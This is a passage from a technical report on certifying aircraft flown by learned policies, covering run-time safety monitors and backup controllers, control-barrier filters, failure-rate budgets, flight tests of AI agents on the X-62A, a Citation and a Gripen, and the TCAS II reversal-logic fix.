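4. If the simulated flight breaks no limit and ends somewhere safe to remain, such as a holding circle, the monitor lets the action through.
5. Otherwise, the backup takes control.

If the backup can recover the aircraft now, it stays safe. The monitor either accepts an action that leaves the backup able to recover the aircraft, or starts the backup immediately. The same argument applies at the next cycle.

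Suppose an aircraft is sinking towards flat ground at 50 m/s, and the backup can pull up with an upward acceleration of 10 m/s². Stopping the descent takes five seconds at an average of 25 m/s, so the aircraft loses 125 m. If one second passes before the pull-up begins, it loses another 50 m, so the monitor must act before the aircraft drops below 175 m. If the monitor runs only once a second and finds the aircraft at 200 m, it must act then, because the aircraft would be at 150 m by the next check.

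The altitude at which the monitor must act is sensitive to the model's assumptions. At twice the sink rate, it must act by 600 m. If a heavily loaded aircraft can manage only 8 m/s², it needs 206 m to recover, and if it starts its recovery at 175 m, it hits the ground at about 22 m/s.

Engineers can also calculate the recoverable states in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the next state is among them. This takes less computing power in flight, but the advance calculation becomes intractable for complex aircraft. Simulating the backup in flight avoids that problem, though long forecasts are more vulnerable to noise and model errors.

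The designers must also decide when to return control to the policy. If they return it as soon as the danger has passed, control can switch rapidly between the policy and the backup, which wears out the actuators. Some systems therefore keep the backup engaged until a separate release condition holds.

### Changing a command as little as possible

The second design adjusts a command instead of replacing it. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in every recoverable state *x*. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the command has to satisfy the control-barrier-function inequality:

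∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*, so the inequality lets *h* fall quickly far from danger but not at all at the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality and that the aircraft can perform.

In the terrain example, *z* is the height, *v* is the sink rate and *u* is the upward acceleration, which can be at most 10 m/s². Ignoring the one-second delay, *h* = *z* − *v*²/20 is the height that would remain after a full pull-up. It changes at the rate −*v* + *vu*/10. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the inequality becomes *u* ≥ 10 · (1 − *h*/(2*v*)). The table shows what happens at a sink rate of 50 m/s when the policy proposes a gentle pull-up of 2 m/s².

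| Height | *h* | Least acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | −10 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 225 m | 100 m | 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 175 m | 50 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 m | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

A switching monitor with the same model would leave the proposal unchanged until 125 m and then command the full 10 m/s². The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and engineers can adjust how early through α. A full pull-up always satisfies the inequality while *h* is positive or zero, so the filter always has a permitted command in this model. On a real aircraft, a gust could push *h* below zero, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

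### How reliable the monitor has to be

If a policy makes one unsafe proposal per 100 flight hours and the target is at most one catastrophic failure in ten million hours, the monitor may miss one unsafe proposal in 100,000:

1/100 per hour × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

A miss here means any failure to prevent the accident, including a backup that starts on time but does not work.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy makes an unsafe proposal than at other times. A shared sensor can easily break this assumption. Suppose one unsafe proposal in 1,000 comes from a faulty altimeter that also feeds the monitor, so the monitor misses it. Those cases cause one accident per 100,000 hours, 100 times the target, even if the monitor catches every other unsafe proposal.

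By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate of one in 100,000 requires the monitor to catch 300,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. Waiting for them to occur in service would take 30 million flight hours, as long as demonstrating the target directly. The advantage of a monitor is that testers can create the situations it must handle, for example by putting a simulated aircraft into 300,000 different dives. The monitor may also be simple enough to prove correct.

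The permitted miss rate also depends on how often the policy needs the monitor to intervene. If that happens ten times an hour instead of once in 100 hours, the permitted miss rate falls to one in 100 million.

### Policies that come to rely on the monitor

Engineers can also run the monitor during training so that the policy never experiences an accident, but the policy may then never learn to avoid one by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They then tested every policy 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

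The table shows how often the spacecraft docked successfully using one of the paper's two RL algorithms and a switching monitor that simulates its backup controller. Some policies received a small penalty during training whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
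| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues report that policies sometimes become dependent on the monitor. The pendulum policies in the same comparison did equally well without it. In docking, the outcome varied between random seeds, and a penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

A policy's success rate can also fail to show how much it depends on the monitor. For a monitor that used a safe set calculated in advance, policies trained without a penalty docked in 85% of 2D runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But with the monitor off, they broke a safety limit in an average of 155 of the 230 steps in a run. When it was on, it overrode them in 242 of 349 steps, or about 2,500 times an hour at one step per second. Policies trained with the penalty broke a limit in only about one step per run.

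Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a monitor and penalising violations directly. Violations in a simulator endanger nobody, and engineers can add the monitor before flight. The worst option was to record the monitor's corrections as if the policy had chosen them. In the 2D task with the precalculated safe set, policies trained this way with the same algorithm never docked.

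Newer work also finds that a system can depend heavily on its monitor. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the monitor and its penalty, one measure of a simulated quadrotor's deviation tripled. With a fixed waiting time in a pendulum task, the monitor intervened in 80.6% of steps. Such a system may be safe, but most of the evidence for its safety concerns the monitor rather than the learned policy.

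### Thales's two computers

Thales has applied the idea to an RL-trained policy on its UAS100 surveillance drone. In one mission the drone follows a car, so nobody can plan its route in advance. Baptiste Lefevre, technical lead for autonomy at Thales Avionics, told Aviation Week that the network receives the current positions every second and returns a direction and a radius of curvature.

Lefevre puts the integrity of such an AI system below 99%, whereas the probability of a catastrophic drone failure should be at most one in ten million. Thales therefore uses two computers. A fast one with relatively low reliability runs the network. A slower one, developed to a high assurance level, checks each trajectory and rejects any that the drone cannot fly or that conflict with its obstacle database.

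The fast computer also proposes contingency trajectories. The high-assurance computer checks these too and always keeps a set of them for ending the flight safely. An untrusted program can therefore help design its own backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same principle, in which the aircraft follows the last trajectory that passed the check if the program fails to find a new safe one.

Lefevre does not say whether his 99% refers to individual proposals. If it did, and one proposal in 100 were unsafe, the drone would produce 36 unsafe proposals an hour. With a target of one catastrophic failure in ten million hours, the second computer could miss no more than one in 360 million of them. Nobody could show that by sampling, but comparing a curve with a list of obstacles is simple enough to prove correct. Keeping the list complete is harder, since a crane that went up last week may not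 be on it. Thales has flown the system in Canada, but Aviation Week does not report how often the second computer rejected a trajectory.

### Storing a network's known mistakes

When a correct answer exists for every state, engineers can find a network's mistakes before flight and store the right answers for those states. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed such a "safety net" for networks that copy the ACAS Xu table. They divided the states into boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network could give any advice in each box that the table would not. In flight, a check module uses the stored part of the table in boxes that failed this test and the network everywhere else.

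Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only intruders with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower tools took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Including all the speeds would give 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, which would take at least eight months at the same rate. They argue that their fixed speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which is not enough to prove the result for other speeds.

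The comparison also allows the network to advise either turn anywhere inside a box if the table advises left at one corner and right at another. About 13% of the boxes allowed more than one piece of advice. The proposal includes a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, develops reusable patterns for such arguments based on the work towards the European and American industry standard.

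In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored each point where their advice was wrong.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
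| Correct advice from the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined systems agree with the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this replaces EASA's statistical generalisation bound with an exact result, since the networks have no unseen cases. But the aircraft must round each real state to the nearest grid point. In the horizontal system, the grid has 41 values for each angle, or one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. The original design interpolates between grid points rather than rounding, so the safety net's advice can differ from the original design's between those points.

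The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the 4.76 and 222.83 MiB their systems use with at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, but the ACAS X figure is for a much larger table. Since their systems round every state and need only the best advisory, an ordinary array with one byte per grid point would do the same job in about 2 and 35 MiB, without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system from 222.83 to about 20 MiB, and they acknowledge that a full ACAS X would need a considerably larger safety net than theirs.

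A policy trained by RL usually has no such table, so engineers cannot list its wrong answers. They could list the states in which it breaks a stated rule, but would still need a backup that can choose a suitable action in those states.

### Objections to relying on a monitor

A monitor needs accurate sensor data to work. If the altimeter reads 100 m too high, the monitor in the terrain example acts at a true height of 75 m, too late to recover. Designers can add independent sensors, check that readings are plausible and watch for components that stop sending signals. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, does not intervene if a part it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in charge. On an aircraft flown by a learned policy, the same design would leave an unproven controller without protection, so a sensor failure should trigger a fallback that does not need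 the failed sensor.

Intervening too often is also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. The system's designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the terrain example, this 1.5-second window runs from 250 m down to 175 m.

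The window must be wide enough to allow for measurement errors. If height errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 m, keeping late recoveries below one in 100,000 takes a margin of 64 m, which fits within the window. With a standard deviation of 20 m, the margin is 85 m, which does not fit, so the monitor will either trigger some nuisance recoveries or miss its safety target. Nuisance recoveries on an unmanned aircraft don't disturb a pilot, but they can still disrupt nearby traffic.

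Some states have no safe backup. The monitor can guarantee that the aircraft never enters them only if the aircraft starts in a recoverable state and behaves as the model predicts. After an engine failure, for example, a holding circle that was safe a moment earlier may be out of reach. No manoeuvre is safe against a faster intruder that is trying to cause a collision, so any guarantee also needs an assumption about how intruders fly. A drone that can hover or land at once has many more safe places to end up than a fixed-wing aircraft.

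Many goals do not take the form of a boundary. Project Bluebird's early RL policy issued 113 instructions in half an hour, and a monitor that checks only separation would have accepted every one that kept the aircraft apart. Engineers can leave safety to the monitor and test efficiency and comfort separately at a lower assurance level if poor performance only costs money. But poor performance can also be dangerous, as when an aircraft circles safely until its fuel runs out. Engineers can turn some of these goals into boundaries by adding a variable to the state. Hobbs and colleagues do this in a spacecraft example by including the remaining fuel and requiring that it never runs out. Other goals, such as giving clearances that a human controller would find sensible, remain hard to express this way.

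### Why perception is harder to monitor

A monitor can check a controller's proposed action without being able to fly the mission. It needs the aircraft's state, its equations of motion and a limit, and physics largely determines whether the action would exceed that limit. But to check a perception network's report that the runway is 200 m to the left, a monitor would already need the runway's position, which is what the network is meant to provide.

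Run-time checks for perception therefore mostly look for signs that the network may be wrong. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, examines two such checks for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The first estimates the network's own uncertainty, and the second tests whether an image differs from the training data. With simple versions of the second check, familiar and unfamiliar images often receive overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The network may also be right about an unfamiliar image. Valentin asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as unfamiliar even if the network handles it well.

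A monitor can check perception against another physical measurement of the same thing, if one exists. For instance, it can compare the perceived runway position with satellite navigation and a map. There may be no other measurement of an intruder without a transponder. If a camera network is the only component that can detect that intruder, a monitor for the manoeuvre depends on the same network, and the independence assumed in the probability budget no longer holds.

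### What the monitor itself has to meet

The main standard for this arrangement is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. The 2017 edition covered the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a broader title, though its guidance still refers to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include an FAA employee and a Boeing engineer, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

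F3269 calls the unproven part the "complex function". A safety monitor watches this function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is not working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function. ASTM presents this as an alternative or an addition to assurance during design. Applicants must determine the safe boundaries and how much the monitor covers. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the DAL that the safety assessment assigns, which can be level A if the hazard is catastrophic.

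Conventional methods suit these parts well. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "Start the pull-up by *v*²/20 + *v* metres" to code, and the code contains decisions that MC/DC tests can exercise. Engineers must also prove that the recovery works for the heaviest aircraft, the worst permitted wind and the longest delay, and that the monitor always finishes its calculation in time.

The policy must not be able to interfere with the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time. Thales ensures this with separate computers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, Sherifi (2024) suggests separate software partitions and a backup developed under existing standards. If the policy stops sending proposals, the backup should take over.

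Designers must check a monitor with several rules for conflicts and gaps, as they would other symbolic systems. For example, if an aircraft is close to the ground with an intruder above it, one rule requires a climb and another forbids it. Designers can build one recovery system that considers both dangers, which gives better solutions but takes longer and is more expensive. They can also keep the rules separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues note that the second approach may break a less urgent limit, such as the edge of a permitted flying area.

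Engineers also have to specify when the monitor must not act. Auto GCAS, for example, must not pull up during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air. If a learned policy also flies the landing, the ground-collision monitor would be off when the aircraft is closest to the ground. To monitor the landing too, engineers would have to give it its own boundary, such as a corridor around the approach path, and prove that the aircraft can recover from anywhere inside it.

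## What flight tests have shown

Learned controllers have flown fighters, a business jet and small drones. These flights show that a policy trained in a simulator or in the air can control a real aircraft for minutes at a time. They are weak evidence about rare failures, because there have been few flights and engineers often changed the software between them. A pilot on board the crewed aircraft could take over, and permission to fly depended more on protections like this than on what was known about the policy.

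### Air combat in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test air-combat agents trained in simulation. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) describes the first flights, in early December 2022, when several agents flew the aircraft over a few days. According to DefenseScoop (2024), by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and flown an agent against a real aircraft in a mock dogfight.

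Pilots on board could switch the agent off, and DARPA said in 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights. The Secretary of the Air Force later sat in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat, and the 310th Space Wing reports that no one touched the controls in front of him.

Edwards Air Force Base counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, or about 4,800 per flight. In a civil project under DO-178C, engineers would have to trace and retest each change. On the X-62A, a safety trip system can disconnect the agent and return control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this design let the team update an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness issues.

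This is run-time assurance in practice. It also means that the 21 flights tested more than one policy. They are better evidence about the trip system than about any single policy, as long as the team did not change the trip system too.

In April 2026, agents flew the X-62A using data from a real infrared sensor and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). This kind of sensor measures the direction to a target but not directly its distance, so the agents had less complete information than a simulator can supply. The success rate cannot be calculated without the number of attempts.

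Testing has since moved beyond this one aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a single switch. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to test teams of agents in combat beyond visual range.

### A Citation that learns in the air

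Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a very different kind of RL on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. Their controller had no training before take-off. It learned from the aircraft's response during each trial, and before each new trial the researchers erased what it had learned (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*).

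The controller's task was to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a commanded rate, one axis at a time. A computer generated the commands, so the tests did not cover how a pilot would interact with the controller. A trial had three stages:

1. For about 20 seconds, the system moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a simple linear model to the aircraft's response.
2. It used this model to estimate the future cost of each control movement.
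3. It followed new commands by choosing the movements with the lowest estimated cost.

The penalty at each step has roughly the form *Qe*² + *Ru*², where *e* is the error in the rate, *u* is the control effort, and *Q* and *R* set their relative importance. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.4, so a penalty three steps ahead counted only 6% as much as an immediate one. The controller therefore solved a short-term tracking problem, which is much simpler than planning a dogfight.

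In the first ten trials, the controller froze its parameters after learning. The researchers then let it keep learning throughout each trial. The full list of 36 trials appears in Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*:

| Method | Dates | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, then freeze | November 2022 and August 2023 | 10 | 5 |
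| Keep learning | August 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Keep learning | December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the early failures, the controller had learned a model with the wrong sign. Suppose one degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 0.4 degrees per second, but noisy data lead the controller to estimate that it raises the rate by 0.1. To raise the rate by one degree per second, the controller would move the elevator by ten degrees, which would lower the rate by four. All three attempts to control roll with frozen parameters also failed.

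The last two failures occurred when pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was flying. It handled flap changes to 15 degrees and lowering of the landing gear. It had also worked, with some oscillation, when the flaps were already at 40 degrees before it took over.

The comparison between the two methods is not entirely fair, because the researchers were also correcting other problems during the early trials. Still, the more successful method poses a problem for certification because it keeps learning in flight, which EASA does not accept. Konatala and colleagues add that the FAA has never certified an adaptive flight control system for use in American airspace.

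### How the Citation was cleared to fly

The learning controller sent electronic commands through the Citation's experimental fly-by-wire system, which turned them into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers had already tested and certified that system for the aircraft. People watched the controller's main variables in real time.

Before the flights, the researchers tested the controller in simulation, then repeated the tests with the code that would run on the aircraft. They also used a search program to find the combination of model errors that most degraded the controller's performance, and adjusted the controller's settings for that case. The search could shift the centre of gravity by up to five centimetres and change the effect of the control surfaces by up to 10%, so it did not cover an estimate with the wrong sign.

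Konatala and colleagues had also planned to connect the flight computer to a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but the aircraft model was not available in a compatible form. Instead, they checked the computer on the parked aircraft by reading the aircraft's sensors and sending dummy commands. A parked aircraft does not pitch or roll in response, so the flight computer apparently did not control a moving aircraft until it was in the air.

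Four of the fifteen requirements remained untested: behaviour in turbulence, quality of the response (including overshoot), handling qualities and engine failure. Engine failure matters most, because the purpose of the project is to help an aircraft recover from faults. The pass mark was also rather loose, as one trial counted as a success despite an oscillating response and a learning phase that was too short. An applicant for a type certificate would need to agree on numerical limits in advance.

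The tests covered speeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. Konatala and colleagues acknowledge that the controller cannot handle large changes in operating conditions.

### The Gripen E trials

The German company Helsing trained its agent Centaur by self-play, having it fight copies of itself in a simulator. Helsing (2025) reports that Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons at an opponent beyond visual range. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

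The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights. On the third, the opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the data that Centaur received from a command aircraft. Varying these conditions is a sensible way to explore an operational design domain (ODD), though three flights can include only a few of the combinations.

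Accounts differ on how much of the flying Centaur did. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* states that the first two flights were "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If so, the trials are much weaker evidence about direct control, because the pilot could reject a bad command before the aircraft moved. Helsing and The War Zone describe real flights in which Centaur controlled the aircraft, but their accounts rely on the companies involved.

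Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, from November 2026, reports that the agents trained for millions of simulated hours and that the trials "validated" their ability in combat beyond visual range. The article doesn't give the number of flights or a failure rate, so it shows that the agents can fly the aircraft but not how reliably.

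### Small drones and a rule-based alternative

Researchers can test a frozen neural policy directly on the control surfaces of a small drone. A crash over an empty field endangers few people, so they can try policies that nobody would yet allow on an airliner. In Norway, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to control the pitch and roll angles of a small fixed-wing drone. In flight it performed about as well as the drone's standard autopilot, without further learning. The interception policy described earlier is another example; it reached stationary virtual targets in real flight.

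NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which has also flown on small drones, makes its decisions with written rules. Each of its monitors checks for one hazard, such as terrain or the edge of the permitted flying area, and has its own recovery manoeuvres. If two monitors call for different manoeuvres, a program that NASA calls the "moral compass" compares the consequences, for example by giving the safety of people on the ground priority over that of the aircraft.

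FLYING describes the X-62A programme as a shift from predictable, rule-based systems to adaptable machine learning. Reviewers can check the order of priorities in EVAA's rules and test each monitor at its boundary. They cannot read the X-62A agent's reasons from its weights, so they have to concentrate on the trip system and the pilot. Readable rules still need flight tests, because a recovery manoeuvre depends on a correct model of the aircraft.

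### Permission to test and a type certificate

A civil type certificate approves a design once the applicant has shown that it meets all the applicable safety requirements. Manufacturers can then build many aircraft to that design and sell them to airlines. An American experimental certificate or a European permit to fly only lets a particular aircraft fly for a stated purpose. The applicant does not have to show that the aircraft meets all those requirements, but the authority restricts where it may fly, in what conditions and with whom on board.

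These restrictions make a much higher failure rate tolerable. Suppose a test programme lasts 20 flight hours and the authority accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the aircraft. That allows one loss per 200,000 hours. At the same rate, the fleet of a thousand airliners from the first section would lose 15 aircraft a year.

Military authorities approve their own aircraft and can accept risks for a mission that a civil agency would not accept for passengers. Their approvals also do not provide a faster route to civil rules for AI. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) finds that work on rules for certifying AI has lagged in military aviation. Military systems must also contend with enemies and weapons, which makes it harder to define the conditions they must handle.

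A civil applicant could reuse some of the evidence from a military test, such as recordings of how a policy responded to gusts, but the military permission does not carry over. Similarly, the civil approval of the Citation and its fly-by-wire system does not cover the learning controller.

### What a few dozen hours can support

By the 3/*n* rule, 36 flight hours without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is at most about 8% per hour, or one failure every 12 hours. A system that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of flying 36 hours without one. Showing that a system meets the target for major failures, one in 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 600 years for an aircraft that flew 500 test hours a year.

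The 36 actual Citation trials were shorter still, at around 100 seconds each, or about one hour in total. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with each record at 95% confidence, assuming that the software stayed the same and, for the fighters, that no flight had a safety failure.

| Trials | Record | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | 21 flights | 13% per flight |
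| X-62A, April 2026 | 8 flights | 31% per flight |
| Gripen E, 2025 | 3 flights | 63% per flight |
| Citation, continuous learning | 26 trials, 2 failed | 22% per trial |

The assumption of unchanged software is plainly wrong for the X-62A, so its real limits are higher.

A good record of this length can be weak evidence of safety, as an early adaptive controller shows. Konatala and colleagues trace self-learning flight control back to the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s. The third X-15, which carried an adaptive controller, landed after each of its first 64 flights. That record supports an upper limit of about 5% on the chance of losing the aircraft on any one flight. On its 65th flight, in November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. An electrical disturbance and a misread instrument contributed to the loss of control, and an oscillation in the adaptive controller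 then prevented recovery.

Short test programmes are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a fault appears in 10% of flights, 21 flights have an 89% chance of revealing it. If it appears in one flight in 1,000, the chance is 2%.

### What simulation missed

Errors in a simulator often affect every flight, so even a short flight test can expose them. One such error is leaving out delay. The altitude controller in the section on proof removes a fifth of the error at each step, and its certificate assumes a current altitude measurement. The aircraft still settles if the measurement is seven steps old, but at eight steps the controller keeps correcting an error that has already reversed, and the oscillation grows. The proof is still correct for the model without delay, but the aircraft no longer matches that model.

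On the Citation, the learning software updated its model 1,000 times a second, but some airspeed and altitude readings arrived about 300 milliseconds late. Bøhn and colleagues found that their drone policy transferred from simulation to flight only when training included a substantial control delay and varied the simulated aircraft's behaviour.

Sensor noise was a problem on the Citation because the controller learned from sensor measurements. Noise makes a fixed controller's commands less precise, but in a controller that learns in flight, it can also corrupt the model used to choose every later command. This probably happened when the Citation controller's model had the wrong sign. The researchers could not study the effect properly in simulation because they had no accurate models of the aircraft's sensors.

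Actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces, also behave differently from their simplest models. The Citation team's basic model assumed that each surface reached the commanded angle. A more detailed version included the air pressure on the surface, the cables, and the weights and springs in the pilot's controls. In flight, Konatala and colleagues found that one setting improved tracking but made the elevator oscillate more. A reward that measured only tracking error would favour that setting.

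In the flap trials, the controller failed both times the flaps moved to 40 degrees in flight. The failures were partly due to the aircraft model. At large flap angles the airflow can separate from the wing, which makes the aircraft's response less regular and harder to predict. The simulation included only some of this effect.

Engineers can use such findings to correct the simulator and then run many more tests in it. Thirty-six hours at one measurement per second provide 129,600 measurements, enough to estimate typical delays and noise quite accurately. But the altitude sensor from the earlier example, which has a one-in-a-million chance of freezing each second, would have an 88% chance of never freezing during those hours. If it never froze, engineers who built their simulator from the recordings alone would leave that failure out.

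## What systems already in service show

Airliners fly millions of hours a year, so their service records can reveal failures that a short test programme would almost certainly miss. But as of early December 2026, no learned policy and no symbolic AI, as EASA defines it, appears to be in approved civil service aboard an aircraft. The closest civil case, Collins's Recommended Cruise Level, is a supervised network that only gives advice. The available records therefore come from conventional automation and one optimised table.

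### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, went into full-time service in the United States in June 1990. People wrote its rules and the program runs them as written, with no inference engine, so it is rule-based but not symbolic AI in EASA's sense.

TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and divides the distance to each one by the closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. According to the FAA's booklet on the system, between 10,000 and 20,000 feet that is the threshold for a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The system issues the advisory only if the vertical separation is also too small.

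TCAS II chooses the direction of an advisory before its strength. It projects the intruder's path to the point of closest approach and compares it with a climb and a descent by its own aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. With 30 seconds left, the climb gains nearly 600 feet, and the rules require 400 at this altitude. The system avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation, and it picks the least disruptive advisory that works. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one.

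The FAA and its contractors ran millions of simulations during development. They also tried the system on airline flights:

| Trial | Approximate hours | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Piedmont, 1982 | 900 | Pilots could not see the displays |
| Piedmont, 1987 | 1,200 | Pilots could follow the advisories |
| United | 2,000 | Pre-production units |
| Northwest | 2,500 | Pre-production units |

By the 3/*n* rule, 6,600 hours without a failure would show only that failures occur less than once in 2,200 hours. The trials were much more useful for learning whether the advice suited pilots and controllers. The standards body RTCA then published a performance standard with test procedures, and the FAA approves equipment against it through a technical standard order.

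An early study of radar data suggested that 90% of TCAS II advisories would require a vertical displacement of less than 300 feet. Early service showed that the displacement was often much greater, which disrupted air traffic control. Version 7.0, which RTCA approved in December 1997, reduced the displacement and the number of advisories. It also allowed TCAS II to reverse an advisory in an encounter with another TCAS-equipped aircraft.

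### The flaw in the reversal rules

Suppose two aircraft converge at the same altitude. TCAS II advises crew A to climb and crew B to descend, but a controller has just told crew A to descend, and crew A follows the controller. Both aircraft are now descending. To separate them, TCAS II has to reverse its advice so that A keeps descending and B climbs.

Version 7.0 could fail to do this for two reasons. Its calculation assumed that each crew would follow its own advisory. With 20 seconds left, it could predict that A would climb 500 feet and B would descend 500, leaving them 1,000 feet apart, when the real separation would be close to zero. Its rules also prevented a reversal while the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management.

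EUROCONTROL's analysts had identified the problem in 2000, according to its *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). Two aircraft nearly collided over Japan in 2001, and two collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. In both cases a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory, and reversing the advisory might have prevented the outcome.

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, list 12 known incidents from the end of 2000 onwards: eight in Europe, three in the United States and the one over Japan. They estimate the frequency from a single European airline, which had two such events in 14 months while flying 30,190 hours a month:

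2 / (14 × 30,190) = 4.7 per million flight hours

They estimate a 0.46% chance that such an event ends in a collision, which gives 2.2 collisions per 100 million hours. At Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every four years, and 22 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. The estimate is based on only two events, and the 95% range for their frequency is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. But even at the bottom of that range, the collision rate would be more than twice the limit.

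### The correction in version 7.1

Under the new rules, the system checks whether the aircraft is following its advisory. If it isn't, the system predicts separation using the aircraft's observed vertical speed instead of the expected one. In the example, the predicted separation falls from 1,000 feet to almost zero, which can trigger a reversal. The correction also relaxes the 100-foot restriction.

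Several teams tested the correction on encounter models, which generate random encounters with the same statistics as real traffic. Their main measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS II divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. These are some of the simulated results for two TCAS-equipped aircraft, as reported by Zeitlin and colleagues:

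| Encounter model and team | Both crews comply: 7.0 | Both comply: corrected | One crew does not respond: 7.0 | One does not respond: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, MITRE | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European, Lincoln Laboratory | 2.0% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
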